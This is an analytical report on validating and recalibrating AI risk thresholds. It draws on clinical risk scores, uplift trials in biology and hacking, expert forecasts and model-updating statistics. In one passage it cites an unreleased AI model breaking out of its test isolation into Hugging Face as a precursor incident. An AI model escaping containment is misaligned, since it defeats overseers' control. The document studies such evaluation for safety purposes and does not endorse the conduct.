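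Forecasts of test results are the closest match to a patient score, because they can provide both a probability and an outcome. Staff could write down the chance that the model will complete each task before a test, then apply Franck and colleagues' chart to the forecasts afterwards. If models keep completing tasks that staff thought they probably wouldn't, the staff are underestimating progress, and cut-offs based on their judgement may be too high. Good forecasts of test scores would not show that the threshold marks the right level of harm. When the harm has never happened, showing that requires other evidence.

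The number of attempts can also make such data look more informative than they are. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, with each model typically attempting each task eight times. That is about 1,840 attempts per model, but a model that can do one task in a family can probably do others, so the effective sample size may be closer to 80 than to 1,840.

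### Re-testing a frozen older model

A rise in test scores may come from a better model or from better elicitation. A developer could separate the two by keeping an unchanged copy of an older model and testing it again whenever the testing method changes. If the older model's score rises on the same tasks, the rise comes from the change in elicitation.

Suppose an older model scored 40% last year. This year, testers allow more attempts and provide better tools, and a newer model scores 65%. To find out where the apparent gain of 25 percentage points came from, the testers run both models under both years' conditions.

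| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 55% |
| Newer model | 45% | 65% |

The new method alone raised the older model's score by 15 points. When both models are tested with the new method, the newer model scores 10 points higher, not 25. With the old method, it scores only 5 points higher, so the new method raises the newer model's score more than the older model's. With 200 independent tasks, chance can easily produce a difference of 5 points but is much less likely to produce one of 15.

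If the cut-off is 50%, the re-test also shows that last year's result was too reassuring. The older model scores above the cut-off under the new method, though the model itself has not changed and people may have been using it for a year. Whether the developer should act on the new score or move the cut-off is a separate decision.

The comparison works only if the older model is frozen. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions several months apart and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. The service may have changed under the same name, but a language model can also answer differently from one run to the next. Repeating the questions on the same day would have shown how much of the difference was random. Testers should store the exact model and its settings, and run each version of the test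 several times. They should also cut off web access if the answers have since appeared online, because a frozen model could look them up.

METR already does much of this. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the scores of 14 models after METR expanded its task set and changed its testing software. Most new estimates fell within the old margins of error. METR changed the tasks and software together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps both versions' results available. METR came close to the four-way comparison above in an earlier case. In a discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a staff member explained that METR had re-tested the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its updated tasks and run OpenAI's newer o3 and o4-mini on the original ones.

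METR had old estimates for 33 models but left 19 of them out of its January check. Some were no longer publicly available, and others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Outside testers can repeat this check only if developers keep old models running for them.

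## What can a threshold be checked against when the harm has never happened?

Monitoring and re-testing can't show whether a threshold marks the level of harm its developer had in mind, because checking this requires a record of outcomes. The main limit of the medical comparison is that researchers could test EuroSCORE against 317,292 operations, but the catastrophes that AI thresholds guard against have never happened.

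### How little a quiet record proves

A record without a catastrophe is still evidence, and its strength is easy to calculate. If the harm has probability p in each period, the chance of n quiet periods in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the record rules out any p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The borderline value is:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

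If ten comparable models spent 30 months in public use without a catastrophe, those 300 model-months would still be consistent with a risk of about 1% per model per month. At that rate, the ten models together would have a 70% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in a year.

Even this assumes that the 300 months are independent. Ten models on the market at once face the same criminals and defences, so the record may amount to closer to 30 independent months than 300. In that case, the risk could still be nearly 10% a month. Months without harm from older models are also poor evidence about a stronger successor.

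A record without the harm can refute only very high estimates of its risk. For a single model, 29 months without the harm are enough to reject a risk of 10% a month, but rejecting a risk of 0.1% a month takes 3,000 months, or 250 years.

### Safeguards that work hide the evidence

Risk scores for patients have a related problem, even when there is plenty of outcome data. Suppose a score correctly puts 1,000 patients at a 20% risk, and their doctors respond with a treatment that halves it. Only 100 patients have the event instead of 200, so the score appears to be twice as high as it should be. If a statistician then lowers the estimates to 10% to match the outcomes, doctors who treat only patients with a risk of at least 15% will stop treating this group, and its risk will go back to 20%.

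Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019) that the better a model and the treatment it prompts work, the faster the model appears to degrade. Davis and colleagues warn that updating a model on data affected by that treatment can remove the signals that made its score useful. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, using a model that did not change. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the share of true cases that the model seemed to catch was about 40% too low, and the share of its alerts that seemed correct was about 65% too low.

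The distortion can also make a harmful score look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected survival, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help most. They die sooner, as predicted, and the score's discrimination looks as good as before.

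The same paper proves that, in a simplified setting where doctors previously treated everyone or no one, a score that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction can't have improved any decision. Doctors either treated the same patients as before or changed only treatments that made no difference.

If AI safeguards work, the harm doesn't happen and the threshold looks needless. Anthropic tightened its biology safeguards in May 2025. A year without an AI-assisted biological attack fits the view that the safeguards stopped attackers as well as it fits the view that the models could never have helped them. A restriction could also cause harm that seems to justify it. If a developer keeps a hacking model from defenders as well as attackers, flaws may go unpatched and attacks may rise.

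### Which clinical remedies carry over

The cleanest remedy is to keep a comparison group whose care isn't guided by the score. A hospital can withhold the score for randomly chosen patients, or give it to some doctors and not to others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether the score helps. Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding the score becomes hard to justify once it is part of standard care.

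Random comparisons are unacceptable for AI catastrophes. A developer would have to give randomly chosen customers a dangerous model without safeguards and wait to see whether anyone used it to kill people who had never agreed to take part. The developer would also learn almost nothing, because a few hundred customer-months without an incident can't rule out a serious risk. Random comparisons are reasonable only where the worst outcome is minor, such as when testing two ways of handling borderline programming questions.

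Another remedy is to estimate how many events the treatment prevented and add them back. In simplified form, the method of Ansari and colleagues is:

risk without the score = observed risk + (risk reduction from treatment × extra share treated)

If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 30 percentage points, and the score raises the share of patients treated from 10% to 26%, the score prevents the event in 4.8% of all patients. So if 5% still have the event, 9.8% would have had it without the score. In simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. But the method needs a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, which depends on an assumption nobody can test: that no hidden differences between treated and untreated patients distort it.

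This remedy is acceptable for AI because nobody has to go unprotected. It could work for common cybercrime, where a developer might estimate how many blocked requests would have led to a successful attack. For a biological attack that nobody has attempted, the developer would have to guess both the number of attempts and the effect of the safeguards.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also recommend scores that predict outcomes under a stated treatment. AI developers could do the same with little effort by writing down two estimates for each threshold, one for the model with its safeguards and one without. A year without the harm would then at least count for or against the estimate that matches how the model was used.

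Ansari and colleagues found one measure that treatment doesn't distort: the share of patients without an alert who stay well. This holds if the score affects care only through its alerts. The AI counterpart is the record of models that a developer judged below a threshold and released without the stricter safeguards. Serious harm from one of those models would be direct evidence that the threshold was too high.

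### Substitutes for outcomes

Developers can check parts of the chain from harm to safeguards, but not all of it. They can use five kinds of evidence, which differ a lot in quality.

| Evidence | Link of the chain it checks | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trials | Whether an indicator test reflects a real capability | The best available, but goes out of date within months |
| Precursor incidents | Whether the capability leads to harm, and whether safeguards hold | Potentially strong, but the records are poor |
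| Back-testing on past cybercrime | Whether the capability causes as much harm as a risk model estimates | Weak for total harm, and no use in biology |
| Forecasts registered in advance | The judgement behind cut-offs and risk estimates | Good for test results, weak for catastrophes |
| Sensitivity analysis | None directly | Useful for deciding what to measure next |

None of them checks the level of harm that people will tolerate, which is a policy choice.

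### Uplift trials in biology

An uplift trial gives some recruited participants an AI model, withholds it from others, and compares what they achieve. The participants without the model serve as an untreated comparison group, which would be unacceptable outside a trial. Such trials could also narrow the "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic described in its biology tests.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched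 off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

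The trial therefore makes a huge benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Even if ten people in the AI group had completed the core tasks, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

Its value for thresholds is clearest in comparison with a study of similar models on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices answered questions and solved design and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better still, so the participants were not getting the most out of them.

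A threshold based on the computer-based result would have triggered much earlier than one based on the laboratory result. The two studies used different people and different measures of success, so the ratio of 4.16 to 1.42 should not be used as a correction. But the contrast is good evidence that skill at answering biology questions overstated how much these models helped novices in the laboratory. There, the models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

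METR (2026), whose staff helped run the laboratory trial, lists reasons why the trial may also have underestimated the danger. Participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models (40% never uploaded an image, for example), and outsiders can take months to build tools that make a model more useful. The trial also covered only novices following established methods. A trial of whether AI helps experts design new weapons would be much harder to run.

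### A cyber trial that expired before publication

AISI commissioned RAND to run a similar trial in hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 people were given three simulated attacks to complete between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The benefit of AI was mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest one, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills.

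Half of the participants with AI access ran into refusals, so the trial tested the models and their safeguards together. Its results can't show what an attacker with an unrestricted model could have done.

By the time RAND published these results on 28 May, they no longer described what an unskilled attacker could do. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the same team gave the challenges to Claude Code, a publicly available coding agent, running models current in April. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that reflected no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

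The follow-up tested agents rather than running a second trial with people, and the target systems had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond. It still overturns the obvious reading of the first study, that novices couldn't carry out a complex attack even with AI. It also makes the human comparison less relevant in hacking, because testers can measure the agent directly when it does all the work. Biology still requires someone to handle the equipment, so trials with people will remain useful there for longer.

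The main weakness of uplift trials is that they are slow. Developers launched four new frontier models while the biology trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of full-time work. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers apply to each model. It accepts that this works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, so the approach does not suit models with open weights.

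### Precursor incidents and past crimes

A precursor is an event that goes part of the way towards a catastrophe. Precursors are useful because they are more common than the catastrophe. Suppose an attack has to get past three barriers, and each stops 90% of the attempts that reach it. Of 1,000 attempts, 100 get past the first barrier, ten past the second and one past the third. If a risk model predicted that two attacks a year would get past the second barrier and ten did, investigators would know, without waiting for a disaster, that the model underestimated the risk. If the third barrier stops all of the first 30 attacks that reach it, its failure rate is probably below 10%, by the zero-event formula.

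The assumption that barriers fail independently is the weak point, because an attacker skilled enough to pass two of them is probably better than average at passing the third.

The break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model was a precursor of this kind. It showed that isolation, one of the safeguards, could fail during a test. But nobody can estimate a failure rate from a single incident without also counting the comparable tests in which the model stayed contained. According to Jackson and colleagues, records of AI near misses are poor. Experts at the workshop behind their paper pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports because airlines were reluctant to share them directly with regulators. If AI developers reported near misses confidentially to a neutral body, precursors could become the best evidence about the links that trials can't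 test.

Past cybercrime offers far more events, but the totals are too uncertain to test a risk model. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion a year, about 30 times as much. Part of the gap exists because the FBI counts only losses reported to it, while the larger estimate is worldwide and includes spending on defence.

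The plausible range around that $500 billion is also 13 times as wide as the $67.9 billion of harm that their risk model estimates public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add. A back-test on total harm therefore couldn't show whether that estimate was right, double the true figure or entirely wrong. Back-tests of narrower quantities, such as the share of phishing emails that succeed, would be more informative where companies keep good counts. But they would test a risk model on frequent small crimes, which may be a poor guide to rare and very destructive ones.

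### Forecasts on the record

Experts set many thresholds and estimate many risks by judgement. One way to test that judgement is to have them predict results that will soon be known, and then score the predictions. For a yes-or-no question, a common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

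Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the biology trial before they were known. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
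| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected AI to help far more than it did. The virologists' medians were furthest from the result, although the groups were small and the differences between them could be chance. A developer that relied on virologists alone to set a cut-off might have set it too low. But experts do not always overestimate AI. Parry and colleagues note that models have improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected.

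The same people also estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and among those who answered again after seeing the trial's results, it fell to 0.2%. Nobody can check these estimates in any useful time, because ruling out an annual risk of 0.2% would take about 1,500 years without such an outbreak. Accuracy about the trial did not settle the matter either. The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately started from a median of 0.18%, close to the rest, and the middle half of all the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%.

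The survey's conditional forecasts may be its most useful results for checking a threshold. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. Because they gave this estimate before any such result, a developer that later dismissed a fivefold uplift as unimportant would have to explain why it disagreed with them. The forecasters also predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat, and a new trial could test these predictions.

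### Sensitivity analysis and the assumption register

Sensitivity analysis varies the inputs of a risk model to find out which ones matter. Suppose criminals make between 100 and 1,000 attempts a year at some attack, between 1% and 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is then between $1 million and $20 million a year. If the threshold is $50 million, no combination reaches it, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If the threshold is $5 million, the decision depends mostly on the number of attempts, so that is the number to investigate. But if the true number is 10,000, varying it between 100 and 1,000 won't reveal the mistake.

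A second internal check, described by Jackson and colleagues, is whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. If the order holds, the risk model is at least coherent, though it could still be wrong about the world.

The workshop's 22 experts did not agree on how to validate AI risk models. Validating a risk model requires data on the outcomes it is meant to prevent. Jackson and colleagues warn that, without agreed standards, researchers may combine mismatched data into models of doubtful value. They recommend checking components instead, for example by comparing an uplift trial's result with the risk model's estimate before adding that result to the model. The comparison has to come first because once the model includes the result, its estimate will match automatically.

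They consider tracking assumptions more feasible. A register would list each assumption in the risk model, the evidence for it, and the level of confidence in it, so that maintainers could see which assumptions a new incident or test had undermined. The entries below are a proposed starting point, with an extra column for what would change each entry.

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | What would change it |
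|---|---|---|---|
| Novices can't complete a complex cyberattack with AI | Trial by Aguirre and colleagues, 2025 chatbots | None: agents solved the same challenges in 2026 | Tests against active defenders |
| AI gives novices little help in the laboratory | Trial by Hong and colleagues, mid-2025 models | Moderate for those models, low for current ones | A repeat with current models |
| Question-based tests overstate help in the laboratory | Contrast with Zhang and colleagues | Moderate | One trial that measures both in the same people |
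| Very few people would attempt a biological attack | Expert judgement | Low | Several precursor incidents |

A register of assumptions would have helped with the cyber trial, although it doesn't make any of them more accurate. Anyone who had recorded that the evidence came from 2025 chatbots would have known to check again when capable agents arrived.

### Is "calibration" the right word?

There is a good case against a developer calling its threshold "calibrated" when the harm has never happened, because readers may believe that someone has checked the threshold against real events.

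Even when a harm has never happened, evidence about the steps leading to it limits how likely it can be. Suppose a hypothetical attack has one planning stage and two practical ones. If trials show that planning succeeds between 50% and 100% of the time, and each practical stage between 5% and 20%, then the whole attack succeeds between 0.125% and 4% of the time. That range is wide, but it excludes 10% and 0.01%, and better trials would narrow it.

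This argument is sound only if the list of stages is complete and each figure applies to people who have passed the earlier stages. Suppose 10% of novices pass each of the two practical stages. Then 1% pass both if success at one has no bearing on success at the other, but 10% do if the same people pass both. Trials therefore need to follow participants through the whole sequence, as the biology trial did. No trial measures how many people would attempt the attack, so even a perfect estimate of the success rate doesn't give the expected harm.

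"Calibrated" is a fair description of the parts of a threshold that can be compared with outcomes, such as forecasts of test results or the success rates of common cybercrimes, but not yet of a whole biological threshold. A developer could instead state which check it has made, for example that its cut-off matches what novices achieved in a trial of mid-2025 models, and list everything else as an assumption.

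## When should a threshold be recalibrated, and when should it be rebuilt?

When a risk score no longer matches actual outcomes, statisticians can adjust its overall level, replace it, or do something in between. A bigger change can fix more kinds of error, but it needs more data, and with too little data it can make the score worse. Developers who revise AI thresholds face the same choice with far less data.

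### Five sizes of correction

Most clinical risk scores are regression models. They multiply each characteristic by a weight, called a coefficient, and add the results to a constant, called the intercept, to get the log-odds of the event. Statisticians can change all or part of this formula.

| Correction | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | old log-odds | 0 |
| Shift the intercept | a + old log-odds | 1 |
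| Adjust intercept and slope | a + b × old log-odds | 2 |
| Re-estimate all coefficients | c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ | n + 1 |
| Add predictors | the same, with m more characteristics | n + m + 1 |

Here x₁ to xₙ are the patient's characteristics.

Leaving a score unchanged is sometimes right. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) notes that a fixed score is inexpensive and easy to explain, and that comparing hospitals' results requires a common standard. Shifting the intercept corrects estimates that are all too high or all too low, as when surgery becomes safer for everyone. Adjusting the slope as well corrects estimates that are too extreme. In the earlier example, patients scored at 10% and 90% had actual risks of 25% and 75%, and setting the slope b to 0.5 corrects the estimates for both groups.

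If b is positive, neither adjustment changes how the score ranks patients, so neither can help a score that has started to rank them badly. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* warns that simple updates work poorly when the effects of individual characteristics have changed. Statisticians may then have to re-estimate every coefficient. They add predictors when they have useful new information, as the developers of QRISK, a British heart-risk score, did for its third version.

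### One shift, worked through

By the end of the British and Irish heart-surgery series, EuroSCORE predicted that 7.6% of patients would die, and 2.8% did. The shift in log-odds that turns one average into the other is:

a = ln(0.028/0.972) − ln(0.076/0.924) = −3.55 + 2.50 = −1.05

A patient with a score of 10% has log-odds of −2.20. Subtracting 1.05 gives −3.25, which is a risk of about 3.7%.

This shortcut only approximates the intercept that a statistician would fit to individual patients. Suppose 90% of patients have a score of 3% and the other 10% have a score of 49%, which also averages 7.6%. Shifting everyone by −1.05 brings the average down to only 3.5%. Reaching 2.8% takes a shift of about −1.31, which would turn a score of 10% into 2.9%. The shortcut corrects too little whenever patients' risks differ, and the error grows as their risks spread out.

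### Choosing the smallest change the data justify

Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to choose between these corrections in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*. Statisticians first re-estimate all the coefficients on the new patients. They then compare this refitted model with simpler versions, starting with the simplest:

1. If the refitted model isn't significantly better than the original, keep the original.
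2. Otherwise, compare it with an intercept shift. If it isn't significantly better than that, use the shift.
3. Otherwise, compare it with an adjustment of intercept and slope. If it isn't significantly better, use the adjustment. If it is, use the refitted model.

Each comparison uses the likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to the outcomes that actually occurred:

test statistic = 2 × (log-likelihood of refitted model − log-likelihood of simpler model)

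Suppose a model has 14 characteristics and an intercept, so refitting estimates 15 numbers. At the usual 5% significance level, the statistic has to exceed 25.0 in the first comparison, 23.7 in the second and 22.4 in the third. If the statistic is 40 when the refitted model is compared with the original, some change is justified. If it is only 10 when the refitted model is compared with the intercept shift, the statisticians stop and use the shift. The shift accounts for 30 of the 40 points, and re-estimating the other 14 numbers adds only 10, less than the 14 that chance alone would add on average.

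In one of Vergouwe and colleagues' examples, the refitted model was significantly better than the original but overfitted, meaning that it had been fitted to chance patterns in the sample. Its calibration slope in an internal check was 0.86. Someone who compared only these two models would have adopted all 15 new numbers. The closed testing procedure instead selected an intercept shift, which did not overfit.

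The procedure can also select a large change. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues, 2017) extended it to a model with three possible outcomes for pregnancies that doctors could not locate by ultrasound. The original model was based on 197 women, only 12 of whom had an ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb). The new data, from the same hospital, covered 1,422 women, including 128 with ectopic pregnancies. Simple recalibration greatly improved the predictions, but the procedure still selected a full refit, as there was little reason to keep coefficients estimated from so few women.

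### Five strategies for lung transplants

In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) tested what happens when statisticians repeatedly update a prediction model. They used data from 2,853 US patients treated between 2007 and 2009 to build a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They tested it on 10,948 patients treated from 2010 to 2015. Mortality was 17.8% in the first group and 13.2% in the second, so the original model predicted too many deaths in the second group.

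The researchers compared five strategies: never updating, using the closed testing procedure, shifting the intercept, adjusting the intercept and slope, and refitting all 15 numbers. They updated the model every one, two, four or eight quarters, using only the data gathered since the last update, and tested each updated model on later patients. An average quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. The table gives the calibration slopes, for which 1 is ideal.

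| Strategy | Every quarter | Every 2 quarters | Every 4 quarters | Every 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| Closed testing | 0.118 | 0.754 | 0.724 | 0.577 |
| Shift intercept | 0.758 | 0.781 | 0.760 | 0.755 |
| Adjust intercept and slope | 0.771 | 0.839 | 0.809 | 0.802 |
| Refit everything | 0.021 | 0.180 | 0.499 | 0.570 |

Quarterly refitting made the model's risk estimates almost meaningless as probabilities. According to the fitted calibration line, the actual risk was about 13% for patients given a 5% risk and about 14% for those given a 50% risk. The model could still rank patients slightly better than chance.

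The model that was never updated has a respectable slope because its main fault was its level, which the slope doesn't measure. The Brier score, the average of the squared differences used earlier to score forecasts, is a better overall measure. It was 0.118 without updates and 0.113 with either form of quarterly recalibration. Quarterly refitting also scored 0.118, and its advantage over never updating was not statistically significant, although Schnellinger and colleagues conclude that every kind of updating beat never updating.

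Updates that re-estimate many numbers do badly on small samples because each number is estimated from very few events. Sixty deaths spread over 15 numbers is four deaths per number, whereas an intercept shift uses all 60 to estimate one. The problem is worse for rare characteristics. If five patients in a quarter have a certain characteristic and each has a 13% risk of dying, about half the time none of them will die, and a refitted model will estimate the risk for such patients as close to zero. In seven of the study's 24 quarters, no patient had the large rise in creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble) that the model used as a predictor, so those quarters provided no information about that predictor's coefficient.

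Refitting the model every quarter did less damage when the researchers used more data, the latest two years. The calibration slope rose to 0.761, and the Brier score matched that of simple recalibration. Adjusting only the intercept and slope on the same data still produced a better calibration slope, 0.917.

The closed testing procedure gave only partial protection. In the quarterly test, it selected no change 12 times, a simple recalibration seven times and a full refit five times. With two quarters of data per update, it never selected a refit, and the updated model's slope was 0.754 instead of 0.118, so the five refits probably did most of the harm. The procedure can also correct too little, because with few patients it may lack the statistical power to detect a real fault, and statisticians will then keep a model they should have corrected.

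The study is a limited guide to practice. The model was weak from the start, with discrimination of about 0.60. The researchers also updated it as if each quarter's outcomes were known by the next quarter, although one-year survival takes a year to observe. They caution that shifting the intercept may work less well when patients' characteristics and the overall death rate change together.

However, *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, which examined the score described earlier, also found that shifting the intercept was more reliable than refitting when there were few recent outcomes, and that a more recent model wasn't necessarily better. Statisticians can also take a middle course, starting from the old coefficients and adjusting them gradually with new data. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*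 recommends a Bayesian version of this for small samples, because it doesn't require waiting for a new dataset as large as the original.

### Why a new score needs a new cut-off

A cut-off only makes sense for the score it was chosen for. In the earlier hospital example, correcting the score without moving the cut-off left some patients untreated.

American doctors faced this problem. From 2013, US guidelines used the Pooled Cohort Equations to estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, at a risk of 7.5% or more. In 2023, the American Heart Association introduced a replacement called PREVENT, which used more recent data, added kidney function and removed race. Among people aged 40 to 79 without earlier heart disease or stroke, PREVENT lowered the average estimated risk from 9.0% to 4.6%.

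*Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what would happen if doctors adopted PREVENT but kept the 7.5% cut-off. The number of adults taking statins or advised to take them would fall from 81.8 million to 67.5 million, solely because the formula had changed. Over ten years, the loss of statin treatment could lead to 77,000 more heart attacks and strokes, but also 57,800 fewer cases of diabetes, a known side effect of statins.

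The March 2026 guideline adopted PREVENT and lowered the cut-offs. Khan and Eaton explain in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* that it recommends treatment at a ten-year risk of 5% or more and calls it reasonable from 3%, after a discussion between doctor and patient. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* gives three reasons: PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than those from the old equations, a 3% cut-off on PREVENT covers about as many people as 5% did on the old equations, and in trials statins did more good than harm at a ten-year risk of 3% or more.

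These reasons mix two aims: keeping the old policy by covering the same number of people, and checking whether that policy was right by comparing benefit with harm. The equivalent of the old 7.5% cut-off under the new equations would be between 3.75% and 4.5%, so the new 5% cut-off for firm recommendations is slightly stricter. In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of switching equations from that of lowering the cut-off. Switching equations at the old cut-off would remove recommendations for 10.4 million adults. Lowering the cut-off to 5% restores them for 7.4 million of those adults, for a net loss of 3.0 million.

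Even a perfectly translated cut-off would not have selected the same people, because PREVENT ranks them differently. Under the firm recommendation, the number of men taking or advised to take statins falls by 3.5 million, while the number of women rises by 0.6 million. The share of adults taking or advised to take statins falls by 4.3 percentage points among Black adults and 1.5 among white adults.

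The guideline also added a criterion under which adults aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3% can qualify if their 30-year risk is at least 10%. Eligibility rises sharply when this and the other weaker recommendations are included. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 11.2 million more adults are eligible, while the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports nearly 25 million. Both found a rise of about 15 percentage points, so most of the gap comes from the size of the populations they counted. Spitz and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the newly eligible group to the 30-year criterion. By contrast, they found earlier that the 2025 blood-pressure guideline, which adopted PREVENT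 with an adjusted cut-off and few other changes, barely altered how many people qualified for treatment.

It is still disputed whether PREVENT's lower estimates are the right ones for this decision. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* found that the old equations overestimated risk in the study population as a whole. Among people not taking statins, however, the old equations were close to accurate and PREVENT's estimates were too low. A doctor deciding whether to start a statin wants to know the patient's risk without one. If enough people now take statins to lower the average risk, a score rebuilt on recent data may include the benefit of the treatment it is meant to guide. People not taking statins may differ from other patients in ways that affect this comparison, but the finding is a reason to check what a newer score measures before trusting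 it more.

### A proposed ladder for AI thresholds

AI developers can also choose between small and large corrections. The steps proposed below only loosely match the clinical ones, because most AI thresholds have no coefficients to re-estimate.

| Correction | What has failed | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Move the test's cut-off | The test ranks models correctly, but the cut-off marks the wrong level of ability | The same models or people scored under old and new test conditions |
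| Re-map scores to risk | The same ability now leads to more or less harm | Uplift trials, attack counts, prices and patching rates |
| Replace the test | The test no longer separates the models that matter, or measures the wrong skill | Several models run on both tests, plus a realistic exercise |
| Rewrite the capability threshold | The harm comes from a different capability | Precursor incidents, or a demonstration of a route the wording misses |
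| Add a risk category | No threshold covers a serious harm | A credible path to the harm, and a decision that it is intolerable |

Recalibrating or rebuilding a threshold does not repair a weak safeguard. If the threshold triggers at the right time but the filters behind it fail, the developer has to fix the filters.

Whether to move a cut-off depends on why the developer chose it. In the earlier example, better elicitation raised a frozen older model's score from 40% to 55%, past a cut-off of 50%. Suppose the developer had chosen 50% because models scoring lower had failed at realistic attacks. It should repeat those attacks with the better elicitation, and may raise the cut-off if the older model still fails. But if the developer chose 50% because human experts score 50%, the cut-off should stay, because the older model was closer to an expert than anyone had realised.

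**Re-mapping** keeps the same test but changes how much harm a given score implies. Suppose a developer will tolerate $20 million of expected harm a year from a type of attack that costs victims $1 million each time it succeeds. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, a 2% success rate reaches that limit. If cheaper computing doubles the attempts, a 1% success rate reaches it, so the developer should act at the test score that corresponds to 1%. This requires a risk model that links scores to success rates, which may be feasible for common cybercrimes but isn't yet for biological attacks.

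When a developer **replaces a test**, carrying over the old cut-off repeats the error of applying the old 7.5% cut-off to PREVENT scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on OpenAI's replacement for the saturated ExploitBench. It would have fallen well below a hypothetical 50% cut-off carried over from ExploitBench, even though it broke into a hardened browser.

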